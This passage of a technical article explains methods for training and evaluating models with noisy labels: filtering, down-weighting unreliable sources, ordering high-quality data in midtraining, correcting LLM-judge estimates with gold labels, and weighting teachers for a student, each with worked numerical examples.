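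Filtering makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. For the special case in which errors within each class are unrelated to anything the student can see, Lang and colleagues prove a bound on the student's extra error that is roughly proportional to

1 / ((1 − α − γ) · √n)

α is the share of positive labels that are wrong, γ is the share of negative labels that are wrong, and n is the total number of labels. If 30% of each kind are wrong, keeping only the cleaner half, where 15% of each kind are wrong, lowers the bound by 19%. Keeping only the cleanest tenth, where 5% of each kind are wrong, raises it by 40%.

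The filter looks for labels that differ from their neighbours', so it misses errors when a source mislabels every example of a certain kind. It may also discard correct labels on unusual examples. Lang and colleagues tried replacing suspicious labels with the neighbours' majority label instead of removing them, but this mostly didn't help. They point out that when most labels on hard examples are wrong, relabelling spreads the error, whereas removing examples only loses data.

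### Training less on unreliable sources

If developers know where each example came from, they can judge whole sources instead of single labels. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ten equally large sources, one of which has half its data corrupted. An example picked at random from the combined data has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but the chance is 50% if it is known to come from the bad source and zero if it is known to come from any other.

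Their method uses the fact that neural networks usually learn regular patterns before they memorise random errors. Early in training, a source with many random errors therefore has a higher average penalty than the others. At each step, the program compares a source's recent penalties with those of the other sources. If its average is more than a set number of standard deviations above theirs, the program adds 1 to a counter, C. Otherwise it subtracts 1, down to a minimum of zero. It then multiplies the source's effect on the weights by

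1 − tanh²(0.005 · C)

This factor is 1 when C is 0, about 0.79 when C is 100, 0.42 when C is 200 and 0.07 when C is 400. All the sources contribute at first, and the program then phases out those that remain hard to predict. It does this before the network starts memorising their errors.

In one test on small photographs, Capstick and colleagues gave random labels to all the images from 4 of 10 sources. Ordinary training on this data reached 57.5% accuracy, and their method reached 62.7%. Ordinary training on clean data reached 67.9%. On film reviews with the same share of randomly labelled sources, their method raised accuracy from 65% to 72%. The method did no noticeable harm when every source was clean.

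The method treats data that are hard to predict as unreliable, but this does not always work. If all sources are equally noisy, comparing them provides no information. Capstick and colleagues warn that accurate data about a minority group could look like noise if they differ from the rest. The method can also trust a flawed source, because a simple systematic error is easy to predict. If an annotator always marked long essays too high, a network could learn the habit quickly, so the penalty would be low and the source would keep its full influence. The experiments tested mostly random corruption, so they provide little evidence about this case.

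### When in training to use the best data

Even if developers know which data are good, they have to decide when to use them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, study a simplified learner that sees each example once and must combine a fixed set of features. They define quality as the variance of the random error in the labels. At the end of training, the learner's error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

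T^(−s) + η · ∫₀ᵀ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt

where

K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

The first term is what the learner has not yet learned after training for time T, and it shrinks faster on easier tasks, which have a larger s. The second term is the noise the labels have added. The learning rate η sets the size of each update, σ²(t) is the variance of the label errors at time t, and b(t) is the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each update. K describes how the effect of old noise fades, and β depends on how quickly the features become less important.

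If β is 2, noise added 99 units of time before the end counts only a thousandth as much as noise added at the end. If training lasts 1,000 units with a constant batch size, and 10% of the data have a variance of 1 while the rest have a variance of 4, using the clean data last makes the noise term about a third as large as spreading them evenly would. Using them first makes the noise term 8% larger than even spreading would, because later noise cancels almost all of their benefit.

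Developers often save their best data for the end, but they usually lower the learning rate at the same time. This suppresses noise, but it also means the model learns least from each of the best examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose the batch size and the order of the data together, and find two cases.

When noise is the main obstacle (s > 1 − 1/β), the order of clean and noisy data makes no difference as long as the batch size is right throughout training. When the clean data arrive, the batch size should fall in proportion to the variance. If the variance is a quarter as large, using batches a quarter of the size keeps the noise the same and gives the learner four times as many updates from the same data. When slow learning is the main obstacle (s < 1 − 1/β), the clean data should come last. Batches should stay as small as the hardware allows for most of training and grow only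 in the last phase.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a recipe for midtraining, the stage in which developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller, selected collection of data. The recipe lowers the batch size when the better data begin, keeps it low and then raises it. For a 15-billion-parameter model midtrained on 108 billion tokens, it raised average test accuracy by 1.70 points over one standard schedule and 2.98 over another. With public data on mathematics and code, it improved on the best alternative by 3.27 points for a smaller model and 5.25 for a larger one.

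These comparisons test the advice on batch size more than the advice on order, because the alternatives were other midtraining schedules. The theory also covers only random errors. Ending with clean data can correct a systematic error on the questions the data covers, but the analysis doesn't guarantee that the correction will extend to other questions.

### Correcting an average with a few gold labels

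None of these methods can detect an error that all the sources share, but gold labels can. The simplest use is to measure how often a model is right when only a cheap judge can mark all its answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge for the bulk of the work and a small gold-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias:

estimate = (average judge mark on all answers) + (average of gold mark − judge mark on the gold-labelled answers)

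Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People check a separate random sample of 200 answers, which the judge also marks, and find that it passed 24 wrong answers and failed 6 right ones. The judge's pass rate on the sample is therefore too high by (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share of right answers among the 10,000 is 71%.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

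(variance of judge marks)/N + (variance of gold mark − judge mark)/n

where N is the number of answers that only the judge has marked and n is the number of gold labels. In the example this is 0.16/10,000 + 0.142/200, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5.3 points. The 200 gold labels alone would give ±6.3 points. The judge alone would give ±0.8 points, but around a figure that is probably about 9 points too high.

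With the judge's marks, the 200 gold labels therefore give an estimate as precise as about 284 gold labels would alone. A refined version of the method gives the judge's marks an adjustable weight, so that a useless judge has no influence. If there are plenty of unlabelled answers, n gold labels used with this version are equivalent to n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold marks. In this example, that is about 320.

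Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a judge with the same accuracy makes 10 mistakes marking the answers. If the judge catches 5 of the wrong answers, it misses the other 5, so its remaining 5 mistakes must be right answers that it rejected. Half of its rejections are therefore mistaken, and each gold label is worth only 1.25. A judge that caught all 10 wrong answers would also reject 10 right ones, and each gold label would be worth 1.8. That figure approaches 2 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

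The limit matters most for the newest models, for which there may be no better judge. It does not apply to a judge that becomes more accurate than the model by running tests or consulting a stored answer. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the theory allows.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, its pass rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × accuracy, so a pass rate of 45% implies an accuracy of 50%. But error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. If the judge actually passes 30% of the second model's wrong answers, the same pass rate implies an accuracy of 37.5%. The paper includes a version of the method that lets the error rates differ between groups of answers.

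Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by measuring the judge's bias on the model in question, but the gold-labelled answers must be a random sample of that model's answers. If people check only the easy ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The method also corrects only the average, so a developer may learn that 29% of the answers are wrong but not which ones to remove from the training data.

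### Choosing teachers for a particular student

When a developer has several teachers, giving the most weight to those that are most accurate on gold labels can be a serious mistake, because a student copies only part of a teacher's error. Li and Cai (2026) show this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a model that learns only how to combine fixed pretrained features.

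As in the misfit identity, a teacher's error has a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. In the simplest case, the student's expected squared error, or risk, is

student's risk = A + inherited error

where A is the error that would remain even after training on gold labels. Suppose A is 2, and a set of teachers has an average squared error of 5, made up of an error of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. If the student filters out the larger error, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3, and it outperforms its teachers. If it filters out the smaller one, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse than they do.

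The best weights for the student can also differ greatly from the best weights for the teachers' own predictions. Suppose one teacher has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 1, while another has an inherited error of 0.1 and a filtered error of 9.9, and their errors are unrelated. Precision weighting would give the first teacher 83% of the weight because its total error is 2, compared with 10 for the second. The student would then inherit an error of 0.70. Giving the second teacher 91% of the weight would reduce this to 0.09.

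Developers can't calculate these weights from unlabelled data, because the teachers' outputs don't reveal which part of an error a student will inherit. Li and Cai prove this with a second example. Each question has three unrelated features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The teachers' answers are

teacher 1: 2u + z + v

teacher 2: −2u + z − v

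The true answer is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v. Without gold labels, everything a developer can observe is the same in both cases, including the trained students. But the table shows that the student's risk depends on which answer is true.

| Labels used for training | Risk if the truth is u/2 + v | Risk if the truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 alone | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 alone | 8.25 | 4.25 |
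| 5/8 teacher 1, 3/8 teacher 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3/8 teacher 1, 5/8 teacher 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Half of each | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Without gold labels, the safest choice is an equal mixture, whose risk is 0.25 higher than that of the best mixture in either case. The example also shows why improvement over the teacher is a poor guide to which teacher to use. If the truth is u/2 + v, teacher 2's risk is 11.25 and its student's is 8.25, an improvement of 3. Teacher 1's student is worse than its teacher by 1, but its risk is still only 4.25, compared with its teacher's 3.25.

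A limited number of gold labels is enough to choose the weights. In this example, the best weights depend only on whether the true answer tends to rise or fall with u, because the two students' predictions differ only in how they use u. Multiplying each gold label by u and averaging gives an estimate of 0.5 if the answer tends to rise and −0.5 if it tends to fall. With 100 gold labels, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and weights based on it raise the student's expected risk by only 0.01.

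For m teachers, developers need to estimate at most m − 1 such quantities, however many features the student has. With n randomly chosen gold labels, the expected cost of imperfect weights is at most

v₀² · (m − 1)/n

where v₀² is an upper limit on the average squared gold label for any question. Fewer gold labels are enough if the developer knows exactly how the teachers were trained, but this is rarely possible for language models.

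A version of the Dawid–Skene assumption also helps. If there are at least three teachers, and each teacher's errors are unrelated to what the other teachers' students learn, unlabelled data determine everything needed to choose the weights except one number, which gold labels can supply. But unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption.

Without such extra knowledge, the method to use is stacking, an established technique. Developers train a separate student on each teacher's labels, then use gold labels to find the best weighted average of the students' predictions. For a linear student, this gives the same result as training on the weighted average of the labels. Developers can also train the student directly on gold labels, which works better once they have enough of them. The teachers are most useful when gold labels are scarce relative to what the student has to learn and when some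 mixture of teachers comes close to the right answer.

Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data. In one set of teachers they built with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. They leave open how large the difference is for real teachers. Their guarantees also do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or penalties such as −log p. Developers can still train trial students and compare them on gold-labelled questions, but a network trained on mixed labels may behave differently from any average of those students.
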